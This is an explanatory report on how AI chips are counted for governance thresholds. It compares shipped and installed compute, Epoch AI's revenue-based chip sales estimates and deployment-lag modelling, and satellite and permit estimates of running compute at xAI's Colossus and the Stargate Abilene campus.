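# Shipped versus installed AI compute in governance thresholds

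## From factory to training run: where compute can be counted

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a specialized processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the best known, and others include Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. "Compute" means the computing power of these chips, and governments have tried to regulate AI partly by regulating compute. They limit how much compute companies may export, ask large holders to report what they have, or place duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of operations to train.

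The amount of compute that counts toward a governance threshold depends on when chips are counted. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Shipped compute here means chips that have left their maker and reached a buyer, whether or not anyone has switched them on. Installed compute means chips that are in a data center with power, cooling and networking, ready to use. The deployment lag is the time between a chip's sale or delivery and its first use. During that time, the chip counts as shipped but not installed.

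### Making the chip

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design chips but do not fabricate them. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading designs, mostly in Taiwan. It prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, each of which yields dozens of dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the die and that modern AI chips require. TSMC then joins dies and memory on a common base, a step called advanced packaging, using its own process, CoWoS. The chip then passes through several more companies.

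| Stage | Who holds the chip | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Die made | TSMC | Wafer output and revenue |
| Packaged with memory | TSMC, for the designer | Packaging volumes, memory makers' revenue |
| Sold | Server assembler, distributor or cloud company | Seller's revenue |
| Built into a server rack | Assembler | Private purchase orders and accounts |
| Delivered | Cloud company or other buyer | Customs entry if the rack crosses a border, buyer's asset list |
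| Installed | Data center operator | Site inventory |
| Powered | Data center operator | Site power |
| Tested | Data center operator | Private test results |
| Used | Operator, often on behalf of a customer | Usage logs |

TSMC's accounts are the closest thing to a public factory record. The company reports wafer revenue by process generation every quarter, and Epoch AI divides this by an estimated price per wafer. For the last quarter of 2025, $8.01 billion in revenue from 3-nanometer wafers, at about $20,000 each, gives about 400,000 wafers. This figure alone is nearly useless for counting AI chips, because most of the wafers become other products, such as phone processors. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took only about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced logic output in 2025, but about 87 percent of its CoWoS packaging capacity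 and 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Packaging and memory production would therefore be better places to count AI chips, but the public records for them are worse. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, and the estimates interpolate between industry analysts' year-end figures.

Two to three months then pass before these parts show up as sales. The data set announced in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) relies on an assumed delay, which its FAQ gives as 12 weeks for logic dies and 8 for packaging and memory. The methodology page gives 10 weeks for logic, with a range of 8 to 14. On either figure, a chip that Nvidia sells on 30 June contains a die that TSMC finished in April and began to package in early May. The delay for logic is counted from when the finished wafer ships, so it excludes the weeks the wafer spent in the factory.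 Orders can go back much further, as Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) mentions manufacturing lead times beyond twelve months for some products.

Sales figures don't include finished chips that are still in stock. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory across all its products in late January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished goods. Accountants value inventory at production cost, so a dollar of inventory represents more chips than a dollar of sales. Epoch AI estimates that an H200, an upgraded H100 with more memory, costs $3,480 to make, and that chips of that generation sold for an average of about $25,600 in 2025. At those figures, $1 billion of H200 inventory would be about 287,000 chips, while $1 billion of H200 sales would be about 39,000. Export rules can keep chips in stock for months, as they did with Nvidia's H20s and H200s for China.

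### Selling and moving it

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer. That customer is often a server assembler, so Nvidia can record the sale before the cloud company that ordered the racks receives them. Epoch AI's ownership estimates start from this revenue and are not corrected for the delay.

Nvidia distinguishes direct customers, which buy from it, from indirect customers, which buy through direct ones. Two direct customers accounted for 22 and 14 percent of its revenue in the fiscal year to January 2026. Nvidia estimates its figures for indirect customers from purchase orders and internal sales data. Its revenue by location is no more reliable as a guide to where chips are installed, because it assigns revenue to the place where the direct customer has its headquarters. A rack that a Taiwanese assembler builds for a data center in Texas can thus appear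 as Taiwanese revenue.

The evidence is different for chips that a cloud company designs for itself. Broadcom oversees the production of Google's TPUs and sells them to Google, so Epoch AI's estimate covers chips that Broadcom has manufactured, which start running after an unknown delay. Amazon announced in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips "landed", which could mean delivered or operational. Amazon also said that customers had taken up all of this capacity, which suggests that the chips were operational.

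Unlike a revenue figure, a customs entry records where a shipment went, but it is harder to tell what the shipment contained. The product codes are broad and, according to World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*, cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. They also miss chips that travel inside other goods. American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import, on net, around 15 percent of the world's chip production to account for its use, but its customs data for 2023 show $40 billion of chip imports, 3 percent of the world total. Most of the rest probably arrived inside finished machines, which customs officers record as machines. According to Consilium Law, the US tariff of January 2026 on advanced AI chips addresses this by covering three codes for computers and their parts and adding a performance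 test.

Trade data are still useful, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) use them to track AI-related imports. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page describes an explorer, launched in October 2026, that combines customs records with domestic production. By its count, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. Such records can reasonably be used to estimate national shares, but not the holdings of a single company.

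### Switching it on

After delivery, the operator has to mount the racks, connect them to power, cooling and the network, and test them. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, has published its power capacity for every quarter of 2025, which makes it unusually easy to see how long this takes. Epoch AI models the delay between Nvidia recording revenue for chips and CoreWeave deploying them as one quarter in the first half of 2025, shrinking to about five weeks by the end of the year.

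The one-quarter figure has decent support. Nvidia first booked meaningful revenue from its Blackwell chips in the last quarter of 2024, and CoreWeave opened its first racks of them to customers in February 2025. CoreWeave's presentations also indicate three months between buying chips and earning money from them. The five-week figure has weaker support. CoreWeave said it had deployed over 50,000 chips "within weeks", but it was measuring from the day it got access to the data center, and the chips may have been bought well before. Chips also sat in warehouses at Microsoft and Amazon in 2025 and 2026, which weakens the other argument, that no company would leave billions of dollars of chips idle.

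Use is the last stage and leaves the least public record. The operator and its customer, often two different companies, hold the logs. Epoch AI notes that, as of early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the compute they used, while Google divided its own among its AI lab, its other products and outside cloud customers. A list of owners therefore shows little about who is training what. Epoch AI has separate estimates of the compute developers use, rather than own, which are accompanied by its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

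### Units

Chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to be a good measure of compute. The H100-equivalent (H100e) rates a chip by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of one H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The ratio compares specifications on paper, and Epoch AI, which uses it throughout its data, calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance.

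US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The definition is in entry 3A090 of the US control list, which the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second (excluding any speed gained by skipping zeros), and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the chip does half as many operations of twice the length.

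For most chips, TPP and H100e give the same ranking and the same ratios between chips. They can differ for a chip with no 8-bit mode, because its H100e is then calculated from its 16-bit speed. If such a chip performed 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, it would have the same TPP as an H100 but count as only half an H100e.

IT power is the electric power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. It is higher than the chips' rated power because servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and network gear. In 2024 CoreWeave added 290 megawatts and 197,000 chips, nearly all H100s and H200s. From these figures Epoch AI derives 1,472 watts of IT power for each chip rated at 700 watts. At that rate, a hall with 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 68,000 H100s. The same hall could run about 48,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which need 2,080 watts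 each. Since a B200 is worth roughly 2.5 H100s, those would be equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. An inspector who knows a site's power but not which chips it uses could easily be wrong about its compute by a factor of nearly two.

### Three kinds of threshold

A stock threshold imposes a limit or duty based on how much compute someone holds on a given date. The enforcer needs to track chips after delivery and decide whether those still in storage count. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100e running and owned about 852,000, on Epoch AI's central estimates. A reporting threshold of 800,000 would have covered the company only if it counted all the chips owned, not just those running. The enforcer must also subtract chips that have gone out of service, because cumulative sales figures still include them.

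Flow thresholds limit how much compute a company may export, or a country may buy, within a period. The main example is the AI Diffusion rule, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. Under these thresholds, compute has to be counted at the sale or the border, where the paperwork is comparatively good. The regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile require applicants for a US export license to add up the TPP of every chip in each item. But a license only records permission to ship, so it does not show when the chips will be put to use or whether they will stay where they were sent.

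A training-run threshold applies once the total number of operations used to train one model reaches a set level, such as 10^26. Only usage logs can settle whether a developer has crossed it. At a sustained 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about 15 days, while 10,000 would need about 146 days. Records of installed chips can only narrow down who could complete such a run within a given time.

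Counting chips at packaging or sale gives a regulator months of warning before they can train anything, though some will sit in a warehouse or end up with someone else. Counting later shows more accurately what is running, but the training run that worried the regulator may already have begun. The easiest place to count is seldom where the danger lies, so a rule may count compute at one point in the chain while the risk arises at another.

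## How many AI chips have been sold: Epoch AI's estimate

Nvidia and its competitors rarely say how many AI chips they sell, but Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, and the press and analysts report its chip prices. Dividing revenue by price gives a rough number of chips sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, rests largely on this calculation. The data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. Epoch AI tries to count every chip that has reached a buyer and is ready to install. The totals therefore measure shipped compute, and converting them to installed compute requires a further assumption about the deployment lag.

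### From revenue to chips

Nvidia splits its data center revenue into compute and networking. Compute brought in $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the nine months after that. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats 95 to 99 percent of compute revenue as hardware, since it also includes a little software and cloud revenue.

The next step is to divide each quarter's revenue among chip models. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish this breakdown, but its executives disclose a good deal about it on earnings calls. For example, Nvidia said that Blackwell, the generation of chips after Hopper (the H100 and H200), brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 and nearly 70 percent of data center compute revenue in the next quarter.

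Prices are the hard part of the estimate because large buyers negotiate discounts, and a reported price may be for a bare chip or for a share of a finished server. Epoch AI therefore uses a price range for each chip.

| Chip | Price per chip | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| A100, the generation before Hopper | $10,000–15,000 | Press reports |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | Analyst estimates and Nvidia's total for the generation |
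| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | As for 2024 |
| H20, a weaker Hopper chip for China, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | Press reports |
| B200 in a GB200 system | $33,000–42,000 | Rack prices, less networking |
| B300 in a GB300 system | $38,000–49,000 | GB200 price plus 10–20 percent |
| Google TPUv7 | $9,800–14,700 | Production cost plus Broadcom's margin |
| Amazon Trainium2 | About $4,000 | One analyst firm's estimate |

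The Blackwell ranges come mostly from the price of the NVL72, a rack holding 72 chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts a GB200 rack at $3.2 to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC puts it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 to $4 million for each rack of the newer GB300. Part of the rack price covers networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately, and part can go to the companies that assemble the racks, so Nvidia's compute revenue per chip is lower than the rack price divided by 72. Public listings for H100 servers generally came to about $35,000 per chip, or $280,000 for the usual server of eight, which was also well above what most buyers paid for the chips alone.

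Dividing $11 billion of Blackwell revenue by about $37,200, the middle of the GB200 price range, gives about 296,000 chips. Nvidia's fiscal quarter ran from late October to late January, so roughly 200,000 of those chips fall in the last calendar quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's January 2026 data list 201,198 B200s for that quarter. The last few digits are not meaningful, because the same revenue gives anywhere from 262,000 to 333,000 chips for the full fiscal quarter, depending on which price in the range is used.

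Converting chips to H100e makes the split of revenue by model matter more. At mid-range prices, $1 billion of H20 revenue in 2024 would be about 82,000 chips but only 12,000 H100e, because each H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's 8-bit speed. The same revenue would be about 35,000 H100e from Hopper chips or about 68,000 from GB200s. Crediting revenue to the wrong generation can therefore change the compute estimate by a factor of two or more, even if total revenue is correct.

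### The check against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a rare direct count. Through October, excluding China, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two dies in each package separately.) Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period.

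The model's total of 6.84 million chips is almost right against Huang's 7 million, but its total computing power is about 7 percent too low. A Blackwell counts as about 2.53 H100e, so the modelled chips come to 10.7 million H100e and Huang's to 11.6 million.

Huang's Hopper count is only a partly independent test of Epoch AI's model, because it was one of the reasons Epoch AI used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than many reports suggested. Huang also said the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, which at $25,000 a chip would have meant 5 million chips. Blackwell is the better test, and the model's estimate there is 15 percent too low. The true gap may be a bit larger, since the head of a listed company is more likely to round sales down than up.

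The model may count some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue, but this would explain only part of the gap. Removing 300,000 Hoppers at about $29,000 each would shift $8.7 billion to Blackwell, enough for about 220,000 more chips at the model's average price of around $39,000. The Hopper count would then be right, but the Blackwell count would still be 240,000 too low. An average Blackwell price of about $36,000 would close the rest of the gap. That is plausible, since HSBC's estimate for a GB200 rack comes to $36,000 per chip, including networking. Epoch AI also suggests that cheaper, less powerful Blackwell versions may have made up a significant share of sales. In that case, more chips were sold than the model estimates, but each had less compute, so the shortfall in H100e would be smaller than 7 percent.

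Most of the 90 percent intervals in the database span about a factor of two, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's intervals are narrower. For Hopper chips in the last quarter of 2024, the interval runs from 15 percent below the central estimate to 17 percent above it. Huang's Blackwell count is 18 percent above the modelled one, which is about as large an error as the intervals allow. It seems reasonable to trust the Nvidia total to within 10 percent and the figure for any one generation to within 20 percent.

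### Google, Amazon and the rest

Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has, and its accounts list no TPU sales, so Epoch AI divides Broadcom's estimated revenue from selling Google the chips by an estimated price per chip. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, of which about 65 percent came from custom accelerators. Google probably accounted for around $12 billion of that. To estimate the price, Epoch AI adds up what a TPU costs to make, including the die, memory and packaging, and then adds Broadcom's profit margin, which it puts at around 60 percent but possibly anywhere from 50 to 65. If a chip costs c to make and the margin is m, its price is c / (1 − m). A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a margin of 50 percent and for about $14,300 at 65 percent, so the estimated number of chips would be more than 40 percent higher at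 the lower margin. Google has published no count like Huang's to check the estimate against.

Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon has already been badly wrong once. In early January 2026 Epoch AI put the number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million. It had scaled up from two large data centers built for Anthropic, using rough guesses about their share of all Trainium2 chips. In a note in its data that month, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that the total was above 2 million. In February Amazon announced the 1.4 million chips "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure. The difference of 1.1 million chips equals about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4 percent of the world total, so the error hardly affected the global estimate. It would matter more to a regulator applying a stock threshold to individual companies, because it made Amazon's Trainium2 fleet look nearly 80 percent larger than it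 was.

Epoch AI estimates AMD's sales much as it does Nvidia's, but with less information, because AMD combines its AI chips with ordinary server processors in one revenue figure. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is unusual in publishing unit counts. Its annual report for 2025 lists 127,673 chips made and 117,436 sold across all its products, so counting chips made rather than chips sold would give a total about 9 percent higher. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

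Epoch AI says it is least confident in its Amazon estimates. This was clearly right in January 2026, but since Amazon's announcement the Huawei estimates have looked at least as weak, because they are not based on revenue or a company disclosure.

Two omissions have a fairly small effect on the total. Epoch AI leaves out several designers, including Meta, Microsoft and Intel, which it thinks together make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI compute. It also doesn't subtract retired chips. It estimates that Nvidia sold nearly 900,000 A100s from 2022 on, equal to about 280,000 H100e. If all of them had been scrapped by the end of 2025, the world total would have fallen by less than 2 percent.

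### From sold to running

Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, only the roughly 16 million H100e sold by the end of September were running on 31 December. If they take two quarters, only the roughly 12 million sold by the end of June were running. The difference between 20 and 16 million is the fourth quarter's sales. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales by company, lists Nvidia's shipments that quarter as 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 4.5 million.

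Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was between 20 and 30 percent of the world's running compute, depending on the choice of lag.

The evidence for the lag is thin and comes mainly from two statements by one company, CoreWeave. It disclosed a "~3 month installation time" in May 2025 and later said "within weeks", which left out any wait for a building. The three months ran from delivery to CoreWeave, so for chips that Nvidia first sold to a server assembler, assembly and transport would add to the lag. CoreWeave's whole business is renting out AI chips, so it may well install them faster than a typical buyer.

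Epoch AI acknowledges that detailed evidence is lacking and uses a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of about one. Even that range may not cover bad periods. In early 2025 many GB200 racks reportedly overheated, and cloud companies that already had the racks waited months to use them. Epoch AI argues that such problems can't go on for long without hurting sales, because customers would stop buying chips they can't install. Healthy sales would then suggest that there had been no severe bottleneck. Because this inference can only be made afterwards, it is of some use to a researcher studying past installations but much less to a regulator who has to know which chips are running now.

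Different starting points add a smaller error. For example, Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips may already have been running when Amazon announced them. If so, subtracting a quarter's lag corrects for a delay that had already passed.

### Why fast growth widens the gap

A simple formula gives the share of sold chips that are running. Suppose the stock of sold chips grows by a factor of g each year and every chip comes into use L years after its sale. The chips running today are then the ones that buyers had already acquired L years ago, when the stock was smaller by a factor of g^L. So:

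operating share = g^(−L)

The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so g is about 3. With a lag of one quarter (L = 0.25), the share of the stock that is running is 3^(−0.25), or 76 percent. With a lag of two quarters (L = 0.5), it is 58 percent. On a stock of 20 million H100e, about 15.2 million and 11.5 million would be running, close to the 16 million and 12 million that Epoch AI gets from actual sales by quarter.

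The gap between shipped and installed compute depends on how fast the stock of chips grows, as well as on the lag, L, between sale and installation. If sales stopped, every chip would be running within L years and the gap would disappear. When the stock grows faster, a larger share of it was bought in the last few months and is not yet installed.

| Growth of the stock per year | Not yet running, lag of one quarter | Not yet running, lag of two quarters |
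|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 10% | 18% |
| 2× | 16% | 29% |
| 3× | 24% | 42% |
| 4× | 29% | 50% |

Epoch AI estimates that 69 percent of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025, compared with 74 percent of Meta's, although it applies the same range of lags to both companies. Google's holdings grew about 3.7-fold during the year, from 1.36 to 4.98 million H100e, while Meta's grew about 2.8-fold, from 0.83 to 2.31 million. Google's faster growth can explain the gap without any difference in how quickly the two companies install chips. A rule that compared companies by the chips they had bought would therefore overstate running compute more for the faster-growing company.

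With steady growth, a company's running compute reaches any given level exactly L years after its purchased compute does, whatever the growth rate g. If a stock threshold counted running chips instead of purchased chips, the company would therefore cross it L years later. The growth rate matters when a rule applies to holdings on a fixed date, because it determines the gap between the two counts on that date. Neither result is reliable for a company that buys in large batches. A company that receives 100,000 chips in December may have none of them running at the end of the year and all of them running by spring.

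The formula also applies the same lag to every chip. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest go into use almost at once. With g = 3, a uniform lag of one year would give an operating share of 33 percent, and the average lag of eight months would give 48 percent. The real share would be 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3), or 56 percent, because the chips installed immediately include many from the latest and largest quarters. Whenever lags vary, applying the average to every chip understates how much compute is running. Nobody has published data on how widely lags vary, so the size of the error is hard to estimate.

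Worldwide, the lag between selling chips and running them adds more uncertainty than the sales estimate does. Even if the figure of 20 million H100e sold were exactly right, Epoch AI's lag range of half a quarter to two quarters would put running compute at the end of 2025 between about 11.5 and 17.4 million H100e.

### The totals in 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a lower first total of more than 15 million H100e and reported that the chips alone could draw over 10 gigawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that release to 8 January 2026. The Nvidia data used for that total ended in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI had sales data for the last quarter of 2025, and its total for the end of that year was around 20 million H100e.

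Growth has since slowed. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to its *Data Insights*, capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. This slowdown is to be expected, because a stock eventually grows at the same rate as the additions to it, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

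Epoch AI sees some signs that sales are slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026. Google's suppliers have had no such lull. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e in compute and twice the previous quarter's total. If Rubin sales rise steeply and the first racks are as troublesome as the first GB200s, sales growth and the lag before chips are installed could both increase, and each would raise the share of chips waiting.

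If the 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025 grew 2.6-fold in a year, the total would reach about 31 million by mid-2026. At that growth rate, a one-quarter lag between sale and operation would mean that 79 percent of the total, or about 24 million H100e, was running. A two-quarter lag would reduce that to 62 percent, or about 19 million. The share not yet running would be slightly smaller than at the end of 2025, but because the total would be much larger, the amount sold and not yet running would rise from about 4 million H100e to nearly 7 million in six months, assuming a one-quarter lag.

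## How much compute is running: Colossus, Abilene and the view from outside

Sales records give only a wide range for how much compute is running worldwide, because nobody knows how long the average chip sits before it is installed in a data center. Another approach, used by Epoch AI, is to estimate how many chips each data center can run and when they started, using satellite images, permits and company statements. The images show cooling equipment, most of which has to be outdoors because the chips give off so much heat.

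### From cooling units to chips

Cooling units, backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Once Epoch AI has found a site, it looks for permits. Air-quality permits are especially useful because diesel generators need them, and the permits usually list the number and size of the generators. Backup power often matches a site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less, so counting generators alone can underestimate a site's demand.

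Cooling is a more direct guide. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which lets it predict a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power is usually 1.2 times IT power at the big cloud companies' sites and 1.4 times elsewhere. The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting.

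At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and its model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed a water flow that converts to about 212 megawatts. Based on product specifications, the model could be off by up to a factor of two, but in practice its estimates have been between 77 and 118 percent of reference values. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data after finding larger errors. Epoch AI also expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which seems a safer guide. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, that means an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between about 71 and 140 megawatts.

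Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious external cooling.

The last step is from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

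Server overhead covers the rest of the server, and IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers equipment outside the AI servers. If the chip type is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner had bought one quarter earlier. The chip estimate for such a site already assumes a deployment lag, so it can't be used as an independent test of that lag.

A regulator would also find the method hard to reproduce from the published description. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its methodology but not detailed instructions for analyzing the images.

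### Colossus 1 and 2

Elon Musk's company xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, built Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux building in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024 and the first 100,000 H100s to 2 September, 131 days later. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, gives 122 days. Mobile generators arrived in June, according to Cleanview, so xAI did not have to wait for a full grid connection.

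SpaceX also reports that it brought the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days, which is harder to reconcile with the images. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to 28 February 2025 and has the cluster running around 19 October, 233 days later. The company probably started counting in July, long after work on the site had begun. Some of the gas turbines still weren't fully connected on 8 September, so the cluster probably wasn't running much earlier than Epoch AI estimates.

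In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI's timeline puts the site's IT power at 239 megawatts that month, 490 in April and 946 in June, so the claim was about five months early.

The evidence for the June figure is a little weak. SpaceX's filing lists 430 megawatts of "compute power" for the first two clusters and describes over 400 more as a future expansion. Epoch AI multiplied the total of 830 by its overhead factor of 1.14 to get 946 megawatts, then checked whether the site could support it. It found enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough electricity for about 900. This is good evidence that most of the expansion was running, but not that all of it was.

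Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e in September 2025, after xAI removed some of the site's chillers while adding cooling towers. The estimate returned to 276,000 in November. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s and described the cluster as fully operational. That was published the day before the image that lowered Epoch AI's estimate. The chips probably never left the building, although the reduced cooling may have limited how many could run at once. If they did stay, a regulator using cooling to measure installed chips would have undercounted them by about a quarter.

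### Abilene

The campus in Abilene, Texas, is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion data center project involving OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The site's compute is unusually easy to estimate because its eight buildings are nearly identical. Crusoe disclosed 50,000 Blackwell chips per building. At 1,833 watts of server power per chip, multiplied by 1.14 for overhead, each building needs about 104 megawatts, close to the 103 megawatts Crusoe reported.

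| Milestone | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work begins on site | April 2024 | February 2025 | May 2024 |
| First racks | By August 2024 | By October 2025 | June 2025 |
| First power for chips | By August 2024 | By October 2025 | By about June 2025 |
| First large cluster or building fully running | September 2024, 139 MW | October 2025, 239 MW | September 2025, 103 MW |
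| Full power, or latest estimate | July 2025, 340 MW | June 2026, 946 MW, with more planned | November 2026, 824 MW |
| First dated evidence of training or large jobs | February 2025, jobs on over 150,000 chips | May 2026, Grok 5 in training | July 2025, early training workloads |

The power figures are IT power. In March 2025, Crusoe planned to energize the first two buildings by the middle of that year and complete the other six by mid-2026 (Raffetto, 2025, *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings*). It met the first date, but the last two buildings were probably not running until November 2026.

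Epoch AI has estimated the size of the Abilene buildings quite accurately, but it has repeatedly put their starting dates too early. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it judged from an image dated 26 September 2025 that Buildings 1 and 2 were both likely to be fully operational. Its current timeline, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), shows only Building 1 running on that date and Building 2 starting in late December.

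The next error was larger. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four buildings were operational, with about 0.5 million H100e. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which is the capacity of two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records the correction, which moved the operational date of Buildings 3 and 4 from 1 April to late May. The April estimate was twice the correct figure, although the buildings did look complete from above.

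Buildings 3 and 4 may not have been full even by late May. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Oracle as saying it delivered 131,000 chips at Abilene in the quarter from June to August 2026, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. That implies about 69,000 chips in the earlier quarter and about 200,000 across the two, the number needed to fill Buildings 3 to 6. If only 69,000 had arrived by the end of May, Buildings 3 and 4 were about 31,000 chips short of full.

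The November date for Buildings 7 and 8 has a similar weakness. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 8 looked in March 2026 much as Building 3 had in September 2025, and that Building 3 had needed another seven months. But Building 3 needed nearly eight months on Epoch AI's revised timeline, which would move the estimate for Building 8 from early November to about November 18.

### From power-on to training

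Crusoe started construction at Abilene in June 2024 and had power in the first two buildings within a year (Crusoe, 2025). Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025, and early training and inference workloads were running by 22 July, according to OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025). (Inference means running a finished model, usually to answer users.) It took until late September to fill Building 1 and until late December to finish Building 2. A regulator that counted each building's full capacity from the day it had power would have been about three months early for Building 1 and six months early for Building 2.

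Besides mounting and connecting the racks, the operator has to replace failed servers and get the network working. A large training run divides each step among thousands of chips that have to wait for one another, so one bad network link can slow the whole job. Inference needs much smaller groups of chips, so a half-finished building can start serving users well before it is ready for a large training run.

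NVIDIA describes working with OpenAI on the "bring-up" of the first cluster of 100,000 chips in GB200 racks, which then completed several large training runs. This was probably Abilene, whose first two buildings hold that many chips. The first model that OpenAI publicly tied to the site was GPT-5.5, in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (29 April 2026). So the first large run began in the ten months after the first racks arrived, but the public dates do not narrow it down much further.

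The dates for Colossus are no more precise. xAI had 100,000 chips running at Colossus 1 in September 2024 and reported jobs on more than 150,000 in February 2025. The first cluster at Colossus 2 came seven months before the SpaceX filing, quoted by Willison (2026) on 20 May 2026, that described Grok 5 as already in training. The training run could have begun at almost any time in between.

Researchers often have to assume the delay between construction and operation because they can't observe it. By default, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a roof's completion and first operation, or longer if cooling or power is still missing. For another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, Epoch AI (2026) assumes six months between the end of construction and full operation of a building. Company announcements don't establish the delay either, because some companies call a site operational when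 it first draws power and others when a cluster is online.

### OpenAI's gigawatts

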